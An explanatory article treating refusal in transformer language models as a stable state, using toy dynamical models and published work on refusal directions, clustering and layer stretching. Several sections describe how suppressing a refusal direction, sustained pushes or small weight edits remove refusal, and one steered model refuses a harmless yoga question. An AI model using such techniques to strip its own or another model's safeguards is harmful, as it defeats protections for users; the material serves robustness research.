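# Refusal as a stable state in a language model's layer-to-layer dynamics

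## Refusal inside a transformer, and the vocabulary of stability

A language model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with something harmful, and the refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The model performs a long chain of internal calculations before it produces the first of those words. If the model's weights are public, researchers can read every number in that chain and alter the numbers partway through to see whether the model still refuses.

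If refusal is a stable state, the effects of small changes inside the model should fade, and the model should still refuse. Only a change above some size should make it answer. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change step by step, has precise terms for this behavior. But mathematicians developed many of these terms for systems that run forever under one unchanging rule. A language model is not such a system, so some of the terms need to be adapted.

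### The residual stream and the layer update

Most current chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it: each one reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update on. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer is the hidden state, or activation, at that layer. With x(l) for the hidden state at layer l, the rule is

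x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

where f_l stands for everything layer l computes. It has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

The equation has the form of a discrete-time dynamical system, a rule that turns the state at one step into the state at the next, with the layer number in place of time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, traces this reading to 2017 work on residual networks, in which researchers noticed that computers also approximate the motion of a physical system by adding an update at each step. Because attention mixes tokens, the full state consists of all the tokens' hidden states, and a change to one token's vector can spread to the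 tokens after it.

### Fixed points, basins and small changes

A perturbation is a change to the state that comes from outside, such as a tap on a pendulum. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as the pendulum hanging straight down at rest. The pendulum balanced exactly upright is also at a fixed point, but only the hanging position is stable. After a tap, friction brings the hanging pendulum back to rest where it was, while the upright one falls.

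When a system has several stable states, the basin of each state is the set of starting points that lead to it. Basins are like the two sides of a mountain range, where rain falling on each side runs to a different sea. The crest is the boundary, and two drops that land a centimetre apart on either side of it end up in different seas. Similarly, a tiny change to a starting point near a basin's boundary can change which stable state the system reaches.

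The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a very small change in a step's input on its output. For a lever it is a single number, the distance one end moves for each millimetre at the other. For a transformer layer, a small change d(l) in the hidden state becomes roughly

d(l+1) = J_l d(l), with J_l = I + f_l′(x(l))

where I is the identity matrix, which passes a vector through untouched, and f_l′ is the matrix of derivatives of f_l. The identity term has a consequence that is easy to miss. A layer that ignores a push does not erase it; the push just rides along in the residual stream. For a push to die out, some layer has to write an update that cancels it.

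A toy with a single number shows the terms at work. Put a ball on a landscape with two hollows, of height (u² − 1)²/4 at position u (a textbook shape that Farid also uses), and let each step move the ball downhill by a tenth of the slope:

u → u + 0.1(u − u³)

The fixed points are the hollows at −1 and +1 and the ridge at 0. The Jacobian is 1.1 − 0.3u². It equals 0.8 in either hollow, so each step shrinks a small displacement by a fifth. On the ridge it equals 1.1, so each step enlarges a small displacement by a tenth. A ball that starts in the right-hand hollow returns to +1 if it is pushed to 0.1, but ends at −1 if it is pushed to −0.1. The return from 0.1 is slow, and the ball reaches only 0.25 after ten steps and 0.89 after thirty.

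### Depth, generation and training

A language model changes on three time scales, which Farid calls clocks. On the depth scale, one hidden state moves through the layers while the weights and the prompt stay fixed. On the generation scale, the model makes a complete pass through the layers to pick each token, then appends the token to the text before the next pass. On the training scale, an optimiser adjusts the weights, and each adjustment slightly changes how the model computes on the other two scales.

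Whether refusal is stable is therefore at least three questions. Over depth, the question is whether a change at layer 10 still matters at the last layer. Over generation, it is whether a reply that has begun to answer a harmful request can turn back into a refusal some sentences later. Over training, it is whether the behaviour survives further updates to the weights. The answers may differ, and during training even the components that produce refusal change. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the refusal circuit of Llama-3-8B, the subset of components that supports refusing, through successive checkpoints of safety training and found that its composition drifted gradually.

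### Why "attractor" is loose language for a forward pass

Papers on hidden states often use a stronger word than "stable": "attractor", which means a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches as time goes to infinity. For instance, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports "angular attractors" in a large image model, where hidden states converged in direction with depth and perturbations partly corrected themselves.

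Such behaviour may well be real, but the word implies more than a forward pass can provide. A forward pass has few steps. Farid puts the range at 6 to about 100 layers, and notes that asymptotic notions have to be replaced with finite-time versions. In the toy above, ten steps were not enough to tell a returning ball from one stuck near the ridge. The rule also changes at every step, because each layer has its own weights. Layer 13 may move a state that layer 12 leaves unchanged, so in general the whole stack has no single fixed point.

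Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, accept both limits and define a basin by its outcome: a set of states that lead to the same output after the remaining layers have run. They stress that this definition is operational and finite-horizon, and does not describe an attractor basin in the strict sense. The basin depends on the layer, because few layers remain to correct a push near the end of the network. In an experiment on a GPT-style model, they suppressed the information that attention brings in from other tokens, starting at a chosen layer. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression began later, though the effect varied from token to token. The refusal and compliance basins that researchers have mapped in Llama 3 8B Instruct are also basins in this finite-depth sense.

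The strict vocabulary does fit some language models. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so a state that the block returns unchanged is a true fixed point. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models for 128 rounds and measured how far each hidden state lay from its final value. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. Inside a settled loop, each layer has its own resting state, so the hidden state travels round a closed cycle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per round and stays below that for the rest of the experiment. *Solve the Loop* (2026) builds "Attractor Models", which repeat a module until the state has nearly stopped changing.

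Looped models also give some evidence of how refusal develops over repeated steps. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by the hidden state of Ouro-1.4B. It did almost as well after one loop as after all four (0.960 against 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Refusal took longer to develop, with the refusal rate on harmful requests exceeding the rate on harmless ones by 0.26 after one loop, 0.57 after two, 0.73 after three and 0.74 after four. The behaviour had therefore more or less levelled off, although the model's hidden state never becomes stationary. This suggests that a stable output does not require a stationary hidden state, though four loops are few and the comparison combines two separate studies with different prompts.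 Since ordinary transformers have no stationary state, tests of stability in them should measure the output.

### Reading refusal from hidden states

To test whether refusal recovers, an experimenter needs a way to see it in the hidden state. The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens, the fixed markers that stand between the user's instruction and the reply. They averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted:

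r = (mean over harmful instructions) − (mean over harmless instructions)

The result is a vector r, the refusal direction, and the component of a new hidden state along it indicates how far the model leans toward refusing. Each layer and token position yields a candidate, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on held-out prompts. They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding r to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing the component along r suppresses refusal.

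The refusal direction does not seem to be specific to transformers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a rotation could map this direction from a transformer into models that mix information between tokens by recurrence instead of attention. It still influenced refusal there, strongly in one model and more weakly in another. They also found that a direction estimated from a layer's fresh output, f_l(x(l)), could strengthen refusal in two transformers under attack, whereas one estimated from the accumulated sum, x(l), made the text incoherent. Arditi and colleagues got usable directions from the sum in all 13 of their models, so the fresh output may be the better source only for the particular defence that Bosco and Srinivasan tested.

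### One direction or several

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether refusal has a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of directions, each built from up to five perpendicular vectors, where any mixture of the vectors with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They found these cones in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tried, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in small models.

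Wollschläger and colleagues also found that intervening on one of two perpendicular directions changed the other in later layers, even though the two do not interfere with each other at the layer where they are measured. A layer's Jacobian need not preserve right angles, so a push along one direction can leak into another as it passes through the layers. The researchers then imposed a stricter condition, that intervening on one direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and still found several refusal directions that met it.

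Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from safety refusals to replies that a request is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Adding any of them still had much the same effect, raising refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Suppressing the safety signal distinguished the kinds better, since the model still refused non-safety prompts at a rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

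In the most recent paper, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the dimension of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, with further directions adding almost nothing. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, safety refusal needed one direction. Five directions did not fully capture refusal when the models were instructed to decline everything, including a question on nuclear fission and fusion.

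Much of the disagreement arises because Wollschläger and colleagues count the directions that work, while Wang and colleagues count how many of them are needed. Both can be right about safety refusal, and Wang and colleagues did find several distinct directions that each gave comparable control alone. The number needed may also be low partly because of the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links the low number to safety datasets whose example answers repeatedly begin with the same few words, which can limit the changes made by training to a few dimensions. The risk for a test of recovery is that a hidden state can return to its old value along r but remain displaced along another direction that also matters for refusal.

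### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful prompts and answer nearly all harmless ones, so this contrast alone cannot distinguish a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

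The group then appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Normally the models answered "No". A push along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while a push along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the group's LessWrong post pointed out that "No" is also a refusal word, so the second result could mean either that the model's judgement was unchanged or that the push simply favoured negative words. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may indeed act shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal. The harmfulness result is better evidence because "Certainly" is not a refusal word.

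Later measurements support the separation, with some variation between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The study compared four models. Refusal appeared to depend on harm specifically in only two of them; in a third it tracked moral content more broadly, and the fourth was unclear. *HARC* (2026) found that the angle between the two directions changes with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) scores the two separately, using a classifier for harm and another measure for how strongly a hidden state supports refusing. If the harm score recovers after a model is disturbed, that does not show that refusal will recover too.

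### Single pushes, repeated pushes and weight edits

A single push changes the hidden state once, at one layer and one token position. The classical idea of stability applies most directly to this case. For refusal to be stable against single pushes, every push below some size must leave the remaining layers producing the same refusal the model would have given without it. The change to the hidden state may persist in directions that don't affect the reply. Most of the five predictions that stability theory makes about a disturbed hidden state concern single pushes.

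A repeated push makes the same change at every layer or every token position. It acts like a steady wind on a pendulum, which comes to rest at a new angle because its old resting position is no longer a fixed point while the wind blows. Stability here means that the model still refuses under constant pressure, up to some strength. Recovery is a separate property that one can observe only after the push stops. The additions of Arditi and colleagues were repeated pushes, since they acted at one layer but on every token. Their results show that a sustained push can move a model between answering and refusing, but don't establish whether the model would have recovered from a brief one.

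In the same model, a push toward refusal can die out over the layers but still take effect over generation. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, on harmful prompts that it had answered. They added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and estimated how likely a refusal word had become from layer 10 onward. Its log-probability was 1.7 above normal at layer 10 (a factor of about five), 1.6 at layer 12 and 0.6 at layer 14. At the output, the refusal word was slightly less likely than without the push. When they made the same addition at every generated token, the model refused 65% of these prompts, with an uncertainty range of 50 to 78%, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of equal size produced refusals in about 13%. Because the model had originally answered these prompts,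 the state that withstood the single push was compliance. The experiment did not measure whether refusal withstands a push toward compliance.

A weight edit changes the parameters and therefore f_l. In the landscape picture, it reshapes the hollows without moving the ball. The model then runs the edited rule on every prompt, so a forward pass cannot recover the old one. For weight edits, "refusal is a stable state" would have to mean that a basin for refusal still exists after a small edit and still captures the harmful requests it captured before. That property is independent of the others, because a model could recover from every brief push to its hidden states and still lose its refusals after a modest change in its weights.

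## What stability theory predicts about a disturbed hidden state

The ball between two hollows can stand in for a chat model with 32 layers. Let x be one number that records how far the hidden state leans toward refusing, with refusal at +1 and compliance at −1, and let every layer apply the ball's update:

x(l+1) = x(l) + 0.1(x(l) − x(l)³)

A harmful request starts at +1 and stays there unless disturbed. Near +1, a small displacement shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per layer, which leaves about 0.0008 of its original size after 32 layers. Near the ridge, a small displacement grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer and becomes about 21 times larger over the same 32 layers. Nobody has shown that a real model follows this rule. The toy model is useful because one can compute all its consequences exactly and compare them with theorems about somewhat more realistic networks.

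### Layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the velocity of a moving point at every position. The simplest way to follow the point on a computer is Euler's method, which takes the current velocity, moves along it for a short time h, and repeats:

x(n+1) = x(n) + h f(x(n))

This is the residual update with an explicit step size. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) assumes that all N layers share the same f and sets h = 1/N. The hidden states then approach the exact path of the differential equation as N grows. The proof requires f to be Lipschitz, meaning that the values of f at any two points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points.

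Whether disturbances decay depends on a further condition. Let x be the undisturbed state and y the disturbed one. The one-sided Lipschitz condition is

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ λ‖x − y‖²

The left side is the inner product of the difference in velocity and the difference in position, and it is negative when the two points are getting closer. If the condition holds with a negative λ, every pair of points gets closer, and the system is contractive. Fein-Ashley concludes that after n layers the distance between x and y is at most e^(λnh) times the initial distance, so a disturbance decays exponentially.

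The proof shows that one layer multiplies the squared distance between two points by at most 1 + 2λh + L²h². The middle term brings the points together, while the last term, which comes from moving in finite steps, can drive them apart. The bound is below 1 only if h is smaller than 2|λ|/L². Fein-Ashley replaces the expression with e^(2λh), which is accurate only in the limit of very small steps. Finite steps also change the outcome in the toy model, where a state at 3.4 overshoots the ridge in a single layer and ends up at compliance. A ball rolling continuously from there would settle at +1.

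With h = 1/N, the whole network covers one unit of time however many layers it has, so the theorem guarantees a total reduction of only e^λ. Adding layers divides the same decay into finer steps. The toy model keeps its step at 0.1, so adding layers to it does increase the total decay.

Near +1 the toy satisfies the condition with λ close to −2. The theorem then gives a factor of e^(−0.2), or 0.82, per layer, while the true factor is 0.80. But the theorem assumes an idealised model in which f acts on one vector, with no other tokens involved. Fein-Ashley tested it on random ten-dimensional linear systems, not on a transformer. The theorem establishes what would follow if a trained network contracted, but it does not show that any trained network does.

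### Why contraction can only be local

Two different prompts also give the network two different starting states. If λ were negative everywhere, the difference between a request for a bread recipe and a request for help with a burglary would decay just as a disturbance does, and a deep enough network would treat them alike. Refusal and compliance also could not both be resting states, because the distance between two resting states stays fixed, while in a contractive system the distance between any two states shrinks.

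*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the type behind chat models, almost surely gives different prompts different final hidden states. Exceptions require weights from a set of zero volume, and gradient-based training never creates them. This rules out an exact merger of two prompts' final states, but the states can still contract toward each other, just as multiplying every number by 0.8 brings different numbers closer together while keeping them different.

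Better evidence comes from experiments that limit how much a network can amplify changes to its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a transformer with 145 million parameters, built so that no change to its input could grow more than tenfold. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required loosening the limit to a factor of 10^264, though this is a worst-case bound and probably far above any amplification that really occurs. Even the tenfold limit, which is much looser than contraction, reduced accuracy by nearly half.

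A useful model can therefore contract only in some places. In the toy model, the Jacobian 1.1 − 0.3x² is below 1 only where |x| > 0.577, but the basin of refusal extends down to 0. At x = 0.3, each layer stretches small differences, yet a state pushed there still returns to +1, because two neighbouring states can move apart while both move toward +1. Finding that a layer stretches small changes at some point is therefore not enough to show that the network cannot recover from there.

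### Tokens that gather into clusters

The most developed theory that treats depth as time follows all the tokens of a prompt at once. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as points on a sphere. Token i moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens, in which token j's weight is proportional to e^(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩). Tokens that point in similar directions therefore attract each other more, and a larger β strengthens this effect. The model is heavily simplified. It has no MLPs and uses the same attention weight matrices at every layer, and most of the analysis sets them to the identity matrix.

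In this model, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point, at least in three or more dimensions. That would leave a language model with no variety in its output. The researchers resolved this paradox by noticing that, in their simulations, tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then took far longer to merge.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that the slow phase exists. Suppose n tokens start in several tight, well-separated groups, where ε measures the width of a group and α is the largest cosine similarity between the regions that different groups occupy. The tokens then stay near their groups for a time of at least

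T = (ε/n) e^((1 − α)β)

which grows exponentially with β. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two groups had formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. A state that lasts very long without being permanent is called metastable. The same thing happens when each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in chat models. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 simulated tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and these barely moved until at least time 500. For a network with a few dozen layers, a state that outlasts the network is as good as permanent.

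The 2024 theorem also applies to disturbances, because it holds for any starting arrangement inside the groups. If a push moves one token off-centre but leaves it within its group, attention draws it back among its neighbours, though it may not return to exactly where it was. If a push moves the whole group together, nothing brings the group back, because the model has no preferred direction with identity weights. This is one reason to expect pushing every token position to have a larger effect than pushing one.

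The idealised model closest to the toy is in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026). In it, a token ends at one of two opposite points, and the unstable equilibrium between them moves because the weights change with depth. Under suitable assumptions a token cannot stay in the middle, but the paper also constructs a case in which the equilibrium drifts back and forth and traps a token there. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) considers random weights, and there too a pair of tokens either meets at one point or ends at opposite points. If the ridge between refusal and compliance moves like this equilibrium, the same push could cross it at one layer but not at another.

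Evidence from trained models gives mixed support. Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity between the tokens of a Wikipedia paragraph in ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained model that reuses the same weights at every layer. The similarity rose through the model's 24 layers, and rose further when they ran it for 48. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports that tokens form groups with aligned directions in the deeper layers of a trained 24-layer model with MLPs, and that similar groups form in GPT-2.

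Farid, however, measured the overall alignment of GPT-2's tokens on a scale from 0 (directions that cancel out) to 1 (all the same). With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 with depth, as the theory predicts. With trained weights, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 through all twelve blocks. Both findings on GPT-2 can be true, since tokens can form groups while their overall alignment stays level. But the trained model's tokens do not gather steadily in the way the theorems describe.

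Training may be the reason. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) added a trainable MLP to an idealised attention model, where attention lowers an energy with two mirror-image minima, much like the two hollows. They proved that in a deep network with the best possible weights, the tokens cluster early and stay near one minimum through the middle layers. Near the end, the MLP can drive them out to reduce the prediction error. The researchers checked this with 64 simulated tokens but did not measure pretrained models. If real networks also have such a final phase, their last layers may amplify a push instead of removing it.

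These results describe tokens of one prompt approaching each other, and none of them is about refusal. In recovery from a push, one token's disturbed state instead approaches the state it would otherwise have had. Only the finding that simple attention can create several long-lived states with unstable regions between them carries over.

### Layer normalization changes the speed of recovery

Transformers also rescale each token's vector to a standard length, a step called layer normalization. The original design, Post-LN, rescales the residual stream after every update. GPT and Llama models use Pre-LN, which rescales only the copy that each layer reads, so the stream itself can grow. The last rescaling before the output removes the length, so the output depends only on the hidden state's direction.

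*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects clustering. Under Pre-LN, the speed at which a token's direction turns is divided by the length of its vector, which keeps growing, so clustering is much slower in late layers. For tokens that start at right angles to each other, the remaining gap in cosine similarity eventually shrinks like e^(−2t) under Post-LN but only like 1/t² under Pre-LN. Between t = 16 and t = 32, e^(−2t) falls by a factor of almost 10^14, while 1/t² falls by a factor of 4.

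This model also leaves out MLPs and ties the attention weights together. It predicts that vectors grow in proportion to depth, but in networks with random weights the growth is closer to the square root of depth. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) used control theory to study growth in trained networks. Their upper bound for Pre-LN rises exponentially with depth, even when training penalises large weights. For Peri-LN, which also rescales each layer's output and is used in Gemma 3, the bound rises only linearly. They did not study whether a disturbed hidden state recovers.

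Together, the two analyses suggest that the late layers of a Pre-LN model correct a change of direction slowly. But the hidden state's growing length also means that a push of fixed size turns it less. An experimenter who compares pushes at different layers should therefore state their size relative to the length of the hidden state.

### The proposal that concepts are attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) hypothesise that a trained language model's layers behave like an iterated function system for each concept. An iterated function system is a finite set of contractive maps which, applied repeatedly, carry any starting set toward the same final set, called the attractor. Under this hypothesis, prompts about the same concept end up in the same small region.

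Chytas and Singh's main example is a set of 28 prompts, seven for each of four fictional worlds such as Narnia and Star Wars. The prompts share almost no keywords, yet at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B their hidden states group by world. Other concepts group at other depths, with books at layer 18, programming languages at 19 and natural languages at 27. They also fitted a single contractive map that, applied repeatedly to the input states, moves them roughly to their positions at layer 24.

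The grouping is real, but it is weak evidence of contraction toward an attractor. The fitting procedure required the map to be contractive, so a good fit cannot show whether the layers themselves are contractive. Grouping by topic is also expected in any network that identifies a prompt's topic. Testing for an attractor would require displacing a hidden state and checking whether it returns, which Chytas and Singh did not do.

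They did steer with their attractors. In a test on toxic language, they subtracted the average toxic hidden state at layer 16 for every token, which cut a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. A measure of overlap with reference texts also fell, from 73 to 61. A sustained push of that size changes the output, but the result doesn't show the effect of a smaller or briefer one.

### Five predictions for refusal

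Stability theory indicates what to look for if refusal is stable, but it does not establish that refusal is stable. The table shows the toy model's state at different depths after a single push from +1.

| State just after the push | 3 layers later | 10 layers later | 32 layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
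| −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.92 |

**The first prediction is that the response to a single push has a threshold.** A push of 0.9 toward compliance leaves the toy refusing, and a push of 1.1 makes it comply. The threshold becomes sharper with depth. The two lowest starting points in the table are 0.2 apart, and after 32 layers they are 1.84 apart. A threshold alone is poor evidence of stability, because a network whose layers did nothing would switch at the same push if it refused whenever x was positive at the end. The hidden state distinguishes the two networks. After the 0.9 push, it moves back toward +1 in the toy but stays where the push left it in the do-nothing network.

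**Prediction 2 is that recovery grows with the number of layers left.** After a push to 0.1, the toy makes up 92% of the lost distance when 32 layers remain but only about 4% when three do. The do-nothing network makes up none in either case, so this prediction is a better test than the threshold. However, the theory also suggests that later layers may add little to the recovery under Pre-LN, and may even undo some of it if a trained network has a final phase like the one in the model of Isobe and colleagues. A real recovery curve could therefore flatten or turn down near the output without ruling out a basin.

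**Prediction 3: the layers correct pushes toward the boundary least.** Three layers undo 79% of a push from +1 to 1.9, but only 4% of an equal push from +1 to 0.1, because the pull toward +1 is weak near the boundary and zero on it.

Directions that have nothing to do with the boundary are safer still. Give the toy a second coordinate y that simply decays:

y(l+1) = 0.8 y(l)

A push of 5 along y never changes x, and 32 layers reduce it to 0.004. A push of 1.1 along x, less than a quarter as long, turns refusal into compliance. This difference grows with the number of dimensions. In a toy system with 4,096 coordinates, the width of the hidden state in Llama 3 8B, a push in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along x, so it would have to be roughly 64 times as long as a push straight along x to reach the ridge. A model can therefore withstand large random disturbances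 and still switch from refusal to compliance after a small push in one particular direction.

**Prediction 4: repeated pushes defeat a state that survives a single one.** Subtract a constant c from x at every layer. The state now comes to rest where the pull toward +1 exactly balances the push:

0.1(x − x³) = c

The left side is largest at x = 0.577, where it equals 0.0385. When c is below this value, a weaker refusal state remains. At c = 0.03, for example, that state is at 0.79 and the ridge has moved up to 0.34, so a single extra push has to move the hidden state only 0.45 to reach the ridge, instead of 1. When c exceeds 0.0385, there is no resting state on the refusal side.

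The state can still take many layers to leave. At c = 0.04, x is still at 0.67 after 32 layers and would need about 170 layers to reach 0. This slow passage past a resting state that no longer exists is called a ghost, and Farid found no study that had looked for one across a transformer's layers. At c = 0.06, x crosses 0 at the last of the 32 layers. A single push of 0.06 would have shrunk to about 0.00005 by then.

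The 32 pushes of 0.06 add up to 1.92, almost twice what a single push needs to cross the ridge, so the comparison is not quite even. Repetition is less efficient here because the layers undo part of each push. Experiments that compare the two methods should report the total size as well as the size per layer. They should also distinguish repetition over layers from repetition over tokens, since the toy model represents only the first. Kompella and Mahajan found that only the push repeated over tokens took effect on Sarvam-30B, which fits the prediction, though their experiment tested the state of compliance rather than refusal.

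**Prediction 5: a weight edit can remove the refusal state, no matter which pushes that state survives.** If an edit builds the constant c into each layer's parameters, the arithmetic is the same as for a repeated push. A toy model that erases 99.9% of any small displacement from +1 therefore loses its refusal state after a change of 0.04 per layer. An edit could also alter the early layers so that harmful requests start at −1 instead of +1. The refusal basin would be as wide and steep as before, but those requests would no longer enter it. Tests that push the hidden state keep the weights fixed, so they cannot detect either weakness.

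*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) examines how much change a clustered state can withstand. It studies LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small correction to a model's weight matrices. In the paper's idealised attention model, the clusters persist through some number of layers if the correction is small enough. Under further conditions on the edited weights, the tokens leave the old clusters at some finite depth. More layers therefore help a network recover from a disturbance to its hidden state, but they also let the effect of a weight edit accumulate.

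Koubbi and colleagues also used 512 held-out samples to compare the hidden states of a real model, Qwen 3 0.6B, before and after fine-tuning. Early in fine-tuning, the first layer at which the states differed by more than 20% was about layer 28, which is also the value they recorded if no layer differed that much. By the end it was about layer 16. Adding random matrices to the weights had little effect on the model's prediction error until the matrices passed a certain size, and their rank made no difference. The rank of learned corrections did matter, and these corrections lined up with the dominant directions of the original weights more than chance would predict. The study measured general language ability and not refusal, but its results suggest that a model's tolerance of random edits is a poor predictor of its tolerance of trained ones.

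## How much trained layers stretch small changes

Researchers can compute how much each layer of a real network shrinks or enlarges a small change in its input. The measurements so far use ordinary text rather than harmful requests. They show that trained layers stretch some changes a great deal, but the total stretching across layers is less than the individual layers would suggest.

### The finite-time Lyapunov exponent

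In many dimensions, a Jacobian stretches some directions and shrinks others. The most that it can lengthen any vector is its largest singular value, written σ_max. For K layers in a row, the product of their Jacobians gives the combined effect on a small change, and the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ = (1/K) ln σ_max(J_K ⋯ J_2 J_1)

At least one small change grows over the K layers if λ is positive, and every small change shrinks if it is negative. The toy model has only one direction and therefore a single exponent, which is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 at refusal and ln 1.1 ≈ +0.10 on the ridge.

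Averaging the exponents of single layers does not give the exponent of the stack. Suppose one layer multiplies east–west changes by 4 and halves north–south changes, and the next layer does the reverse:

J_1 = diag(4, ½), J_2 = diag(½, 4), J_2 J_1 = diag(2, 2)

Each layer alone has an exponent of ln 4 = 1.39. Together they only double every change, so the exponent of the pair is (ln 2)/2 = 0.35. If both layers had stretched the east–west direction, the pair would have multiplied changes in that direction by 16, and the exponent would have stayed at 1.39. Farid calls the ratio of the pair's exponent to the single-layer exponent coherence, κ. Here it is 0.35/1.39 = 0.25, and it would be 1 if the direction each layer stretched most were also the direction the next layer stretched most.

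### Training makes single layers more expansive

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Farid used eleven checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and six of Pythia-160M, which has 12. Both series run from the random initial weights to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, Farid ran eight neutral prompts of 16 tokens each and treated each layer as one map on all 16 hidden states. To find σ_max, Farid multiplied a trial vector by the layer's Jacobian and then by its transpose, repeating this ten times to turn the vector toward the direction the layer stretches most.

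The per-layer exponent in this experiment leaves out the growth of the residual stream itself:

ln σ_max(J_l) − ln(‖x(l+1)‖ / ‖x(l)‖)

A layer that merely doubled everything would therefore score zero. The whole-stack exponent has no such correction.

| Farid's measurement | Pythia-70M, start → end of training | Pythia-160M, start → end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer exponent, averaged over layers | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
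| Whole-stack exponent | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

At the start of training, the per-layer exponent fell with depth in both models. The first layer's exponent was about 1.2 in each, while the last layer's was 0.53 in Pythia-70M and 0.39 in Pythia-160M. The exponents later rose, but not steadily. At step 128, the deepest layers of Pythia-70M had become less expansive, with layer 6 down from 0.53 to 0.22, and all the layers expanded only after that. At 0.22, the most sensitive direction still grew faster than the stream, although Farid describes the dip as contraction.

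By the end of training, the average layer stretched its most sensitive direction about nine or ten times as much as it lengthened the stream, up from about twice at the start. These figures were still rising at the last checkpoint, whereas the whole-stack exponent of Pythia-70M had settled by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. Individual layers became more sensitive, but the directions they stretched lined up less and less.

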